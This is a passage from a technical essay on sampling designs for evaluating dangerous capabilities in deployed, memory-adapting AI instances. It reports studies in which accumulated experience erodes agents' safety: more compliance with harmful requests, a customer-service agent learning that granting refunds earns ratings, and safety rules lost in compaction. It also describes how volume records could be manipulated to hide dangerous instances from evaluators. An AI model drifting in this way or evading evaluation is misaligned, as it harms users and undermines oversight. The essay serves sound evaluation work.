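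Both figures can be correct because flagged users also send ordinary messages. By mid-2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Of these, 0.07% of users is 490,000 people and 0.01% of messages is 1.8 million, or between three and four flagged messages per flagged user. OpenAI rounded both percentages, so the true number per flagged user could be from about two to six.

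Nobody could have worked out one percentage from the other alone. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) gives the formula that would connect them if every message had the same independent chance q of showing the signs:

Chance of at least one in m messages = 1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 0.01% and m at 26, about 0.26% of users would have at least one flagged message in a week. OpenAI's figure is roughly a quarter of that, which suggests flagged messages are concentrated among relatively few people. Detection errors may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warns that small changes in method can change such low figures considerably.

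The company's other estimates show the same gap between users and messages. Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared for 0.15% of users and in 0.03% of messages. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. These two are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave no newer percentages.

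The 0.07% can be read as an instance share. For the 0.01%, OpenAI counted only the flagged messages themselves, so it is not a volume-weighted share. A volume-weighted share would count every message sent by a flagged user, including requests for recipes. If flagged users sent 26 messages a week like everyone else, their volume-weighted share would be 0.07%, the same as their share of users. If they sent 260, it would be about 0.7%, or 70 times the published 0.01%. OpenAI did not report how many messages these users sent, so the volume-weighted share is unknown.

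Rates per conversation have the same limitation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude was disempowering people, for instance by giving guidance that they acted on and later regretted. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried very little of this risk. Someone with one harmful conversation and 50 about programming would therefore add 51 conversations to the total but only one to the harmful count.

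The difference between a flagged message and a flagged instance matters even more for capability, because an instance may have a dangerous ability and seldom use it. Suppose the instances that account for 5% of a fleet's messages can break into computer networks, but do so in only one in 1,000 of their messages. A reviewer who read 60 random messages would have a 0.3% chance of seeing a break-in. An evaluator who tested the instances behind those 60 messages would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the ability, if the test was reliable. Live traffic is therefore much more useful for choosing which instances to test than for replacing the tests.

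### What an evaluator could sign

After 60 clean volume-weighted draws from the example fleet, an evaluator could sign this sentence:

> With 95% confidence, instances that would have scored above the threshold on this test held no more than 4.9% of the fleet's logged adaptation volume on the day of the draw.

The sentence includes "this test" because an ability the test missed would not have counted, and "logged" before "volume" because an instance missing from the operator's records could not have been selected.

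This sentence would overclaim:

> We are 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the operator's AI instances have dangerous capabilities.

Claiming that at most 5% of instances are harmful confuses a share of volume with a share of instances, for which the same sample gives a limit of 89%. It also treats a score below the threshold as proof that an instance is harmless. To support a limit of 5% of instances, the evaluator would have had to give every instance an equal chance of selection in each of the 60 draws, and even then the limit would apply only to scores on the test.

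## Does more adaptation bring more dangerous capability?

In experiments, more adaptation often makes AI agents better at ordinary tasks, but the gains tend to shrink as experience builds up and sometimes reverse. Harmless experience also makes agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, and most of that change comes early. A heavily adapted instance may therefore be no more dangerous than a moderately adapted one, although both may be more dangerous than the base model.

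The audit studies found that larger invoices contain more error on average. The equivalent finding for AI would be that more adapted instances exceed a capability threshold more often. The experiments give only indirect evidence about this, because they measured everyday skills or compliance with harmful requests, usually in a single agent whose memory the researchers had built themselves.

### Ability, willingness and three amounts of experience

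An agent can help a user break into a network only if it is both able and willing, and adaptation can change one without the other. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied began to refuse far fewer harmful requests, but it still failed at more than half of the ones it did not refuse.

If adaptation only weakens refusals, a developer can anticipate the result by training a copy of the base model not to refuse and testing that copy. But if adaptation adds new skills, the evaluator has to test adapted instances.

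"More adaptation" can also mean more experience, more stored material, or more material retrieved for each task. An agent might work through 1,000 tasks, store a paragraph about each, and retrieve three of those paragraphs when it starts a new task. Its experience can grow without its store growing, and its store can grow without the agent retrieving more for each task. Varying one of these amounts in an experiment can give quite different results from varying another.

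### Gains from a larger memory

The largest steady rise comes from agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave such an agent a bank of recorded attempts at earlier tasks. They compressed each recording, which could exceed 15,000 tokens, into eight vectors that the model reads directly. For each new task, the agent retrieved the ten most relevant recordings.

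An agent using Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 31.7% of Google Maps tasks with 500 recordings in the bank and 53.7% with 10,000. It always retrieved ten recordings, so the gain came from finding better matches rather than from reading more. A rival method that stored lessons as text gained less than half as much from the same growth.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues model the success rate as a straight line in the logarithm of the bank's size M:

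Success rate = a + b × log M

Growing the bank from 500 to 10,000 recordings doubles it about 4.3 times, so the 22-point improvement is about five points per doubling. If each doubling helps equally, the first 500 added recordings help as much as the last 5,000.

A deployed instance might not improve this steadily. The bank held only successful attempts, and the researchers had removed repeated clicks and useless scrolling. A larger model had made the recordings, so the agent learned from a more capable system's successes instead of its own history.

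Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, report a similar rise for an agent that writes its own lessons. With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 37.8% without memory to 52.4% after the agent had learned from 1,000 source tasks. The main experiment lists 2,000 source tasks and gives the same 52.4%, so accuracy may already have levelled off by 1,000.

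Some of this improvement came from outside the agent. When it failed a task, it got a correct solution from a stronger model and wrote a lesson based on comparing that solution with its own. If that didn't work, it could use a still stronger model that stood in for a human expert. With help from only the first model, accuracy reached 49.4%.

The agent also gained more on benchmarks whose test questions resembled the source tasks it had practised, with a correlation of 0.89 between similarity and gain. A thousand tasks on an unrelated subject might have added much less, even though an operator would have logged the same volume.

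Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, a November 2026 study of a medical agent, found a much smaller gain. The agent answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays with the help of six image-analysis tools. After each question it rated how useful each tool had been, without seeing the right answer, and stored the rating for similar cases. The researchers varied how much of the question set the agent could add to its memory before they froze it:

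| Share of questions added to memory | Questions for which the agent retrieved a past case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 65.0% |
| 100% | 33.1% | 65.2% |

These figures are for the model Qwen3-VL 32B. The total gain of 1.2 points is 30 more correct answers out of 2,500. Three runs with the questions in random order gave nearly the same final accuracy, so the gain is probably real, but it is small.

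The middle column helps explain why. The agent used a past case only if it was almost identical to the new one, so even with a full memory it retrieved nothing for two-thirds of the questions. If the whole gain came from the other third, accuracy there rose by about 3.6 points. Most of the useful cases came from the first quarter of the questions, and adding the last quarter let the agent retrieve a case for only one more question in a hundred.

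### When more memory makes an agent worse

The clearest reversal is in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026. The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a memory program called Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later. As they fed it training dialogues, they periodically asked it the same 50 questions from IdeaBench, a test of generating research ideas. From each score, they subtracted the score of the same agent with its memory reset.

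Memory improved the score by 7.1 points after 64 dialogues, but lowered it by 10.4 points after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. Stored text levelled off at 3,858 tokens, so an operator who measured volume by store size could have missed much of the experience behind this decline. Periodically condensing the store to about 1,800 tokens did not remove the loss.

The later loss is better established than the early gain. The researchers ran the experiment under two storage limits, but the store never reached either one, so the two runs amount to repeats. Averaged over both runs, the effects were +3.2, −10.4 and −11.6 points. The second run must therefore have shown a change of about −0.7 points after 64 dialogues and −9.3 after 256. The first run's +7.1 may have been partly luck, in which case memory never helped much on this test.

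An agent can also do worse with a larger store of lessons than with a smaller one built from the same experience. The HotpotQA agent normally merges similar lessons and deletes duplicates. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues made it keep everything, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.2%, because near-copies crowded out more varied lessons.

Retrieving more has mixed effects. The HotpotQA agent scored highest, 52.4%, with three lessons from each of its stores, and fell to 48.8% with ten. The medical agent dropped from 65.2% to 64.3% when it could retrieve ten past cases instead of three. But the web agent improved as the number of recordings rose from 3 to 50, perhaps because each took up only eight vectors.

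The benefit of retrieving more can also depend on how much is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a test in which a model answered questions about long conversations. Letting the model read 2,048 tokens of history instead of 512 raised its score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it held all of it.

### Overwriting in the weights

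When adaptation changes a model's weights, new learning can overwrite old. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that this depends on how full the memory is:

Load = I ÷ (κ × M)

I is the information the system must retain, in bits, M is the number of parameters that store it, and κ is the number of bits each parameter can hold, about two according to earlier work. At that rate, an add-on with 10 million parameters could hold about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The proposal is that performance suffers little until the load passes a critical level, and then falls as further learning damages what the model already knows.

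According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether the load alone determines the damage, but several results it cites fit the general idea. One system with a fixed memory of eight vectors recalled all of 4 stored pairs. With 96 stored pairs, it recalled only 32.6% when it made a single update and 88.4% when it made five.

It also matters whether a model learns facts one after another or all at once. When researchers edited facts one after another in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it began to forget catastrophically after about 1,400 edits. Other researchers wrote 10,000 facts into the same model in a single batch. Two instances with the same number of training updates could therefore differ greatly in what they can still do.

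### The same memory can help one model and hurt another

In *REM*, another October 2026 study, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues gave five models the same memory of 300 solved programming problems and asked them to repair 99 software bugs. For each bug, the agent received a short document, arranged by stage of the work, about the most relevant earlier repair.

The three weaker models, which fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs unaided, gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from the document. The two strongest scored 2.0 to 9.1 points lower with every form of memory. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Choosing the right earlier repair for them did not remove the loss. The researchers suggest that the document helps a middling agent find the fault but distracts a strong one that would have found it anyway.

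Each bug is worth about one point, and the comparison uses only one run per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.1 points in its first run but averaged only 2.0 over three. The pattern for strong models also conflicts with other results. In the medical study, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, gained the most, from 83.1% to 85.7%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that larger models gained more from their memory bank, with the largest improving by nearly 28 points on a recipe website.

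Chen and colleagues also found that a memory's length is a poor guide to its value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23 bugs without memory. It fixed 24 when it could read the full record of the relevant repair, which averaged about 111,000 tokens, and 26 with a 540-token document drawn from the same record. The differences are small, but the full record had no advantage over the document, despite being about 200 times as long.

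Volume could still track ability within one fleet, but after a base model upgrade, stored memories that used to raise scores might lower them.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The broadest evidence on willingness comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models learn from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. For the web tests, the agents drew reusable procedures from 812 tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar websites. For the household tests, agents in a simulated home learned from 269 harmless chores and were then given 269 hazardous instructions.

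The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely, before and after it gained this experience. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench are the two web tests.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | Household hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
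| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Every figure rose, by 1.8 to 14 points. Longer prompts did not cause the rise. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART went from 37% to 51% when it learned as it went along, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length.

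Zhao and colleagues tested household agents after every 20 tasks. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B completed just over 800 harmless web tasks, and its rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The researchers describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but three points over 800 tasks is slow, and they ran this test with only one model.

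Household agents behaved unsafely more often when they retrieved seven or nine items of experience per task than when they retrieved one or three, even though every item was harmless. An operator could therefore change the safety of every instance by adjusting the number of items retrieved, without adding anything to any instance's memory.

Part of the rise in unsafe responses reflects ability rather than willingness. Human annotators examined the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the agent had followed a stored procedure, such as opening a container and placing something in it, when it should have refused. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent format its plan correctly. Without the memory, a formatting failure had kept the agent from completing the task.

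The content of the experience can matter more than its amount. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to a GPT-4o agent's harmless experience. The agent became steadily less safe when the added records showed it carrying out the tasks, while unsafe behaviour rose much less when they showed it refusing. With the refusal records, however, the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

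Shao and colleagues, who call such changes "misevolution", observed both gradual and sudden declines in safety. They let two 7-billion-parameter models train on coding problems the models had set themselves, and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for about 50 simulated conversations, then became much less safe by the 60th. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but they could trace it to this incident in their logs.

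Results from a later benchmark suggest that biased feedback can make agents' answers less safe. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that already contained misleading advice, so the study doesn't test whether harmless experience is enough to make answers less safe. Each agent answered three rounds of related questions and stored its answers. Adding these memories made little difference by itself to the average rate of unsafe answers in the question-answering tests, which was 76.2%, 77.5% and 75.2% over the three rounds. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the rate rose from 76.2% to 84.2% and then 85.5%.

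Xie and colleagues also tested agents on workflows with software tools, where unsafe behaviour rose from round to round even without biased feedback. But it also rose in the two models they tested without memory. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour went from 78.3% to 89.2% without memory and from 77.1% to 89.2% with it. The later tasks were probably harder to handle safely, so the rise is poor evidence that accumulated memory made the agents less safe.

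### What each curve means for sampling by volume

The value of weighting by volume depends on the curve's shape and where it crosses the threshold. The table uses the earlier fleet of 100 heavy instances with 10,000 units each, 900 medium ones with 1,000, and 10,000 light ones with 10. It gives the chance that 60 independent draws include at least one exceedance under four simple assumptions.

| How capability changes with volume | Instances above the threshold | 60 volume-weighted draws | 60 equal-chance draws |
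|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, crossing the threshold at 5,000 units | 100 heavy | Over 99.9% | 42% |
| Jumps after 50 units, then stays level | 100 heavy, 900 medium | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Peaks at 10 units, then falls below the threshold | 10,000 light | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Jumps after an incident with a 1 in 100,000 chance per unit | About 20, mostly heavy or medium | 96% | 10% |

A steady rise in capability with adaptation volume favours volume weighting. If capability never fell with volume and nothing else affected it, the evaluator could test only the most adapted instance instead of drawing a random sample, because if that instance scored below the threshold, so would every other. Random sampling is useful because real instances depart from any such rule.

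Even when capability rises steadily with adaptation, the rise is usually much less than proportional. At five points per doubling, as in the map tasks, a heavy instance would score about 17 points more than a medium one, but volume weighting makes it ten times as likely to be drawn. That may be reasonable if the threshold lies between the two scores, but not if both scores are far above it or both are far below it.

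When capability jumps early and then plateaus, as in the household tests, volume distinguishes barely used instances from the rest but not medium instances from heavy ones. Both designs easily find a problem in this example, but the volume-weighted sample would take about half its draws from the 100 heavy instances, which are no more likely to exceed the threshold than the 900 medium ones. If 5% of the instances past the jump were dangerous for a reason unrelated to volume, the extra draws from heavy instances would be largely wasted.

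An early peak is the worst case. The volume-weighted sample would probably find an exceedance, but only about three of its 60 draws would fall on light instances. If one light instance in ten exceeded the threshold, the sample would miss all 1,000 of them 74% of the time. Testing only the largest instances would find nothing. An instance could also have passed its peak by the time of the test, while an older copy of its memory remained just as dangerous.

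The customer-service agent suggests the case that most favours volume weighting. If each unit of experience has the same small chance h of containing an incident that makes the instance dangerous, the chance that an instance with V units has had one is:

1 − (1 − h)^V

As long as this chance is small, it is almost proportional to V. If h is 1 in 100,000, about 9.5% of heavy instances would have had an incident, compared with 1% of medium ones and 0.01% of light ones. This resembles the audit finding that larger invoices are wrong more often. At these rates, volume-weighted sampling would find an exceedance 96% of the time, and equal-chance sampling only 10%.

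The calculation assumes that every unit of experience is equally risky, but a user who deliberately loads a dangerous file makes one unit far riskier than the others. It also assumes that the change lasts, but an agent that later merges or deletes its notes may lose the lesson that made it dangerous.

### The missing measurements

None of these experiments tested dangerous capability in deployed instances that had adapted by different amounts. Their tasks involved maps, trivia, X-rays, research ideas and software repairs, and their safety tests mostly recorded whether an agent complied. A curve for map tasks may not resemble one for hacking, where a single technique may turn failure into success.

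Most of the curves are also averages for one agent or a few runs, but sampling depends just as much on how widely instances with the same volume differ. If heavy instances averaged 40 points and medium ones 30, but scores in each group ranged from 10 to 80, some instances in both groups would exceed a threshold of 70, and we couldn't tell how many from an average curve.

The experiments are short compared with real use. Zhao and colleagues note that deployed agents may keep learning for far more than 800 steps, perhaps indefinitely, and that new kinds of failure may appear later. In the conversational memory test, the gain reversed between 64 and 128 dialogues, so a study that stopped at 64 would have missed the reversal. A regular user could pass 128 dialogues in a few months.

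Real users also choose how much they use an instance. In an experiment, researchers can give the same agent more of the same tasks and attribute any change to the additional experience. In a deployed fleet, heavy users may do different work, as Hicke and Tomlinson found with Copilot. Heavily used instances could be more capable because of the kind of work their users do, even if more of the same work would add nothing. Volume would still be useful for choosing a sample, because it only has to predict capability, not cause it. But the prediction could fail if the mix of users changed.

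An operator could settle much of this by testing its own fleet. It could randomly draw the same number of instances from each of several volume bands, copy each instance, and run the same capability test on the copy with and without its memory. If 5% of heavy instances and 1% of medium ones exceeded the threshold, the operator would have to test about 280 instances in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

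## How should adaptation be measured, and what should the selection weights be?

Evaluators should probably measure adaptation by the total number of new tokens an instance has taken in. They should count imported files in full and subtract nothing when the instance deletes or condenses its notes. The best selection weights depend on what the evaluator wants to know and on how likely each instance is to exceed the threshold, but nobody knows those likelihoods beforehand. A safe compromise is to make half the draws in proportion to token count and half with equal chances. This bounds both the share of instances above the threshold and the same share weighted by token count reasonably well.

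### Five measures of adaptation

An operator could use any of these as the size measure:

| Measure | What it misses | Effect of condensing or deleting memory | Who can most easily change it | Instance with imported memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Length and content | Past count stays the same | Users, by splitting or combining requests | Looks unused |
| Tokens | Whether the instance kept anything | Past count stays the same | Users, by pasting in filler | Counts only what it later reads |
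| Stored memory | Experience it has merged or deleted | Falls | Users and the agent itself, by deleting notes | Counts in full |
| Memory writes | Size and content of each write | Rises if the software logs a rewrite as a write | The agent and the operator's software settings | May count as one write |
| Training updates | Size and content of the training data | Stays the same | Whoever runs the training | Zero if someone installs a finished adapter |

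Interactions are the easiest to count, but a one-word reply and a 300-page manual each count as one. Token counts reflect the difference in length, provided the operator counts each token only once. Chatbots typically reread the conversation before every reply. If a user sends 40 messages of 500 tokens, the new material is 20,000 tokens, but a system that rereads all the messages each time processes 410,000.

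A token count also includes material that had no lasting effect on the agent. An agent may read a million tokens of web pages to write a report and save one line of notes. Stored memory is closer to what will shape the next answer, but its size can stay the same while its contents change completely. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a model with a fixed pool of about 1.07 billion memory parameters that went through 650,000 updates.

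A count of memory writes would register those updates, but the count depends heavily on the software. One system may save a note after every message, and another only at the end of a session. A single write can also be anything from a corrected date to a complete hacking script.

For instances that learn by changing their weights, there is no store to measure, so the operator has to count training updates or the size of the add-on that holds them. Neither measures how much the instance learned. The same paper cites a comparison in which ordinary fine-tuning memorised 40% of the test material, while another method memorised all of it with an add-on of the same size. An operator also can't directly compare 500 training updates with 40 pages of notes. Counting the tokens of training text puts both kinds of instance on roughly the same scale.

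### When memory shrinks

Long-running agents regularly undergo compaction: when the text an agent is working with gets too long, its software replaces some of it with a summary. This reduces stored memory, but the instance may be just as capable as before, and it may have lost the rules that kept it safe.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested whether safety rules survive compaction in 20 real agent configurations, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Only 53% of the rules survived one round, and 10% survived five. In their example, a medical agent loses the line about a patient's penicillin allergy and then recommends a related antibiotic. An evaluator who weighted by stored memory would become less likely to select an instance as it lost its rules. The paper's method, which identifies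 safety rules and keeps them intact, preserved 96% over five rounds, so the number of compactions is not a reliable sign of danger either.

Compaction can also improve performance. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), it raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of data tasks by 6.4 points. But among weaker agents that tended to stop early, it raised the share of long repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls to the model as runs without it. Compaction can therefore shrink an instance's store while inflating a count of its calls.

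Deletion has similarly uneven effects. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) removed parts of the working history of two coding agents. One of them, Mini-SWE-agent, solved 31 tasks when the researchers deleted a quarter of the targeted material immediately, and 69 when they delayed the deletion. Some deletions also made runs much longer, partly because the agents mistook leftover fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them.

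A running total of new tokens avoids most of these problems because it never falls and doesn't count repeated reading. But an instance keeps its high volume even after its user has erased everything, when it may behave like the base model again. Testing such an instance wastes one test, which is a less serious mistake than giving a dangerous instance a low volume because it has tidied its notes.

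### Manipulation, imports and zeros

A user who wants to hide a dangerous instance can delete its old notes or move the important ones to a new instance. A running total prevents hiding by deletion, but not by moving notes.

The operator could also distort the sample without touching the dangerous instances, by running automated chatter through instances it knows to be harmless. Adding 2,000,000 units to the example fleet this way would double the total volume and halve every other instance's chance of selection on each volume-weighted draw. An evaluator can make this harder by using volumes from before the operator learned of the test and comparing them with billing records.

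When a user imports text into a new instance, the operator should add that text to the instance's volume. If a user copies two years of notes from an old instance into a new one, the new one's interaction count is zero, but it may behave much like the old one. Imports are common enough to need this rule. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that 26.6% of users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use skills, which let people share instructions for complex workflows.

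That doesn't solve the problem of a short but decisive file, since a 1,200-token skill adds only 1,200 tokens. Some instances will still show a volume of zero, perhaps because they are unused or because the operator kept no logs for privacy reasons. A design that weights only by volume can never select them, so evaluators should either sample them separately or give every instance some chance of selection that doesn't depend on volume.

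### How much the measures disagree in practice

Data in OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* show how much the choice of measure can matter. Firms at the 95th percentile of usage generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, but message volume explained only 36% of that gap. The rest came from longer and more complex use of each message.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the 36%. If it divided the gap on a logarithmic scale, workers at leading firms sent about 1.6 times as many messages (3.5^0.36) and generated about 2.2 times as many tokens per message (3.5^0.64). A sample weighted by messages would then favour a worker at a leading firm by 1.6 to 1, and one weighted by tokens by 3.5 to 1. Weighting by Codex messages alone would make the ratio 16 to 1.

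Individual workers differ even more. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. The coding figure may be more relevant for an evaluator concerned about hacking.

Rankings can also change with the data source. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, manufacturing has the most intensive ChatGPT use of eight industries but ranks at or near the bottom for use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. An evaluator with only ChatGPT logs would think that manufacturers' systems had adapted a great deal, while one with only programming-interface logs would think they had adapted little.

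The gap between heavy and typical users has grown quickly. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January. Volumes recorded in January would have been badly out of date by June, so evaluators should measure volume shortly before drawing the sample.

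Spending is even more concentrated. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from the corporate-card company Ramp and finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, about 625 times the $16.32 at the median firm. If a fleet's adaptation were this concentrated, about 48 of 60 volume-weighted draws would fall on 1% of the instances. Spending would be a poor size measure, though, because the average price per token fell by 21% in one month.

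The number of requests can stay steady while the models handling them change. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) covers businesses' use of its most capable reasoning models. Between April and November, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), while all requests rose only 1.4-fold.

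All these figures describe use by firms and workers, and most of the token counts cover the models' output, not their input or memory. The figures show that different measures of use give different results, but not which measure best predicts adaptation or danger. An evaluator who can't choose between two measures can make half the draws in proportion to one and half in proportion to the other.

### Deriving the weights from the goal

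How strongly volume should affect selection depends on the quantity being estimated. Let pᵢ be the chance of selecting instance i on each draw, qᵢ the probability that it exceeds the threshold, and aᵢ the amount it adds to that quantity if it does. For the volume-weighted share, aᵢ is the instance's volume vᵢ divided by the fleet's total volume. For the instance share, aᵢ is 1/N, where N is the number of instances.

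The estimate divides each result by its chance of selection, as the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator does. For n draws, its expected variance is:

Expected variance = (1/n) × (Σ aᵢ²qᵢ/pᵢ − a constant)

*Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives an error formula of the same form for choosing which examples to test a model on. The constant doesn't depend on the selection chances, so the evaluator needs to minimize the sum.

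Raising pᵢ slightly reduces the sum at a rate of aᵢ²qᵢ/pᵢ². If this rate were higher for one instance than for another, the evaluator could reduce the variance by shifting some probability from the second to the first. At the best design, the rate is therefore the same for every instance, which means that pᵢ is proportional to aᵢ√qᵢ:

Best chances for the volume-weighted share: proportional to vᵢ√qᵢ

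Best chances for the instance share: proportional to √qᵢ

The following table gives the best weights for three simple relationships between volume and the probability of exceeding the threshold.

| Probability of exceeding the threshold | Best weight for volume-weighted share | Best weight for instance share |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every instance | v | Equal |
| Proportional to v | v^1.5 | √v |
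| Proportional to v² | v² | v |

Plain volume weighting gives the most precise estimate of the volume-weighted share only if an instance's volume is unrelated to its probability of exceeding the threshold. For the instance share, it is most precise only if that probability grows as the square of volume, so that an instance with ten times the volume is 100 times as likely to exceed the threshold. That seems unlikely across a whole fleet, since most measured effects of experience level off.

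The middle row is more plausible. It approximates the earlier rare-incident model, in which each unit of experience had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the instance dangerous. In the fleet of 100 heavy, 900 medium and 10,000 light instances, the best 60 draws for the instance share would then include about 8 heavy, 24 medium and 27 light instances. The best 60 draws for the volume-weighted share would include about 46 heavy and 13 medium instances, and only one sample in seven would contain a light instance.

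An evaluator who wants only to find one exceedance doesn't need an estimate and should test the instances with the highest qᵢ. Under the rare-incident model, testing 60 different heavy instances would find at least one exceedance 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for volume-weighted draws. But if all 60 were clean, the evaluator would have no statistical limit for the other 10,940 instances.

In practice nobody knows qᵢ. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), which studies how to choose test examples for a model, calls its own best selection rule intractable for the same reason, that the outcomes are unknown. A rough substitute is to use a pilot sample to estimate one probability for each group of similar instances. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests applying its selection rules to coarse groups in this way but doesn't test the idea. The square root also reduces the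 effect of errors, since overestimating qᵢ fourfold only doubles the instance's weight.

### Precision if the guesses are right, or a guarantee if they are wrong

Weights that give the most precise estimate can give a poor upper limit after a clean sample, because the limit has to hold even if the guesses about qᵢ are wrong. Suppose the evaluator makes 60 draws with the v^1.5 weights and finds no exceedance. Together, the light instances had only a 0.25% chance of selection on each draw, so all of them could be above the threshold, along with about 185 medium ones. The 95% limit on the volume-weighted share is then about 14%, compared with 4.9% for plain volume weighting.

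The largest reweighting factor in the fleet gives a safe limit for any set of weights. An instance's reweighting factor is aᵢ/pᵢ, its share of the target divided by its chance of selection on one draw. If the largest factor is 3, instances that together make up 15% of the target have at least a 5% combined chance of selection on each draw. After 60 clean draws, the 95% limit is therefore at most 4.87% times the largest factor.

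Plain volume weighting makes this factor 1 for every instance when the target is the volume-weighted share. Giving every instance an equal chance of selection does the same when the target is the instance share. This is a better reason than precision to choose either design, because it requires no guesses about which instances are dangerous. But each design does badly on the other target. Plain volume weighting, for example, left the limit on the instance share at 89%.

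### Three compromises for the example fleet

The evaluator can reduce the influence of volume by weighting each instance by the square root of its volume. A heavy instance has 1,000 times the volume of a light one, but would be only about 32 times as likely to be selected.

Another option is to flip a coin before each draw. On heads, the evaluator selects in proportion to volume, and on tails gives every instance the same chance:

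pᵢ = ½ × (vᵢ ÷ total volume) + ½ × (1 ÷ N)

Each instance then has at least half the chance it would have under either design, so no reweighting factor in either set can exceed 2 in any fleet, however unequal the volumes are. Square-root weights put no fixed limit on the factors, and in this fleet their largest factor for the volume-weighted share is 3.5.

The evaluator could also test all the largest instances and sample the rest, just as auditors test every invoice larger than the sampling interval. In this fleet the interval for 60 draws is 33,333 units, and no instance is that large. Testing all 100 heavy instances anyway would exceed a budget of 60 tests, so the last row of the table assumes 160 tests, with one for each heavy instance and 60 draws from the others using the half-and-half mixture.

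| Design | Average number of heavy, medium and light tests | 95% limit on volume-weighted share, if clean | 95% limit on instance share, if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of volume, 60 draws | 9, 24, 27 | 17% | 9.8% |
| Half-and-half mixture, 60 draws | 15, 16, 29 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| All heavy instances, then 60 draws from the rest | 100, 29, 31 | 4.5% | 8.7% |

With 60 draws, the mixture gives lower limits on both shares than square-root weights do. In the earlier example with 550 exceedances, the standard deviation of the estimated number of exceedances falls from 1,290 with plain volume weighting to about 430 with square-root weights and 410 with the mixture. Equal chances would reduce it further, to 310, but would give a very imprecise estimate of the volume-weighted share.

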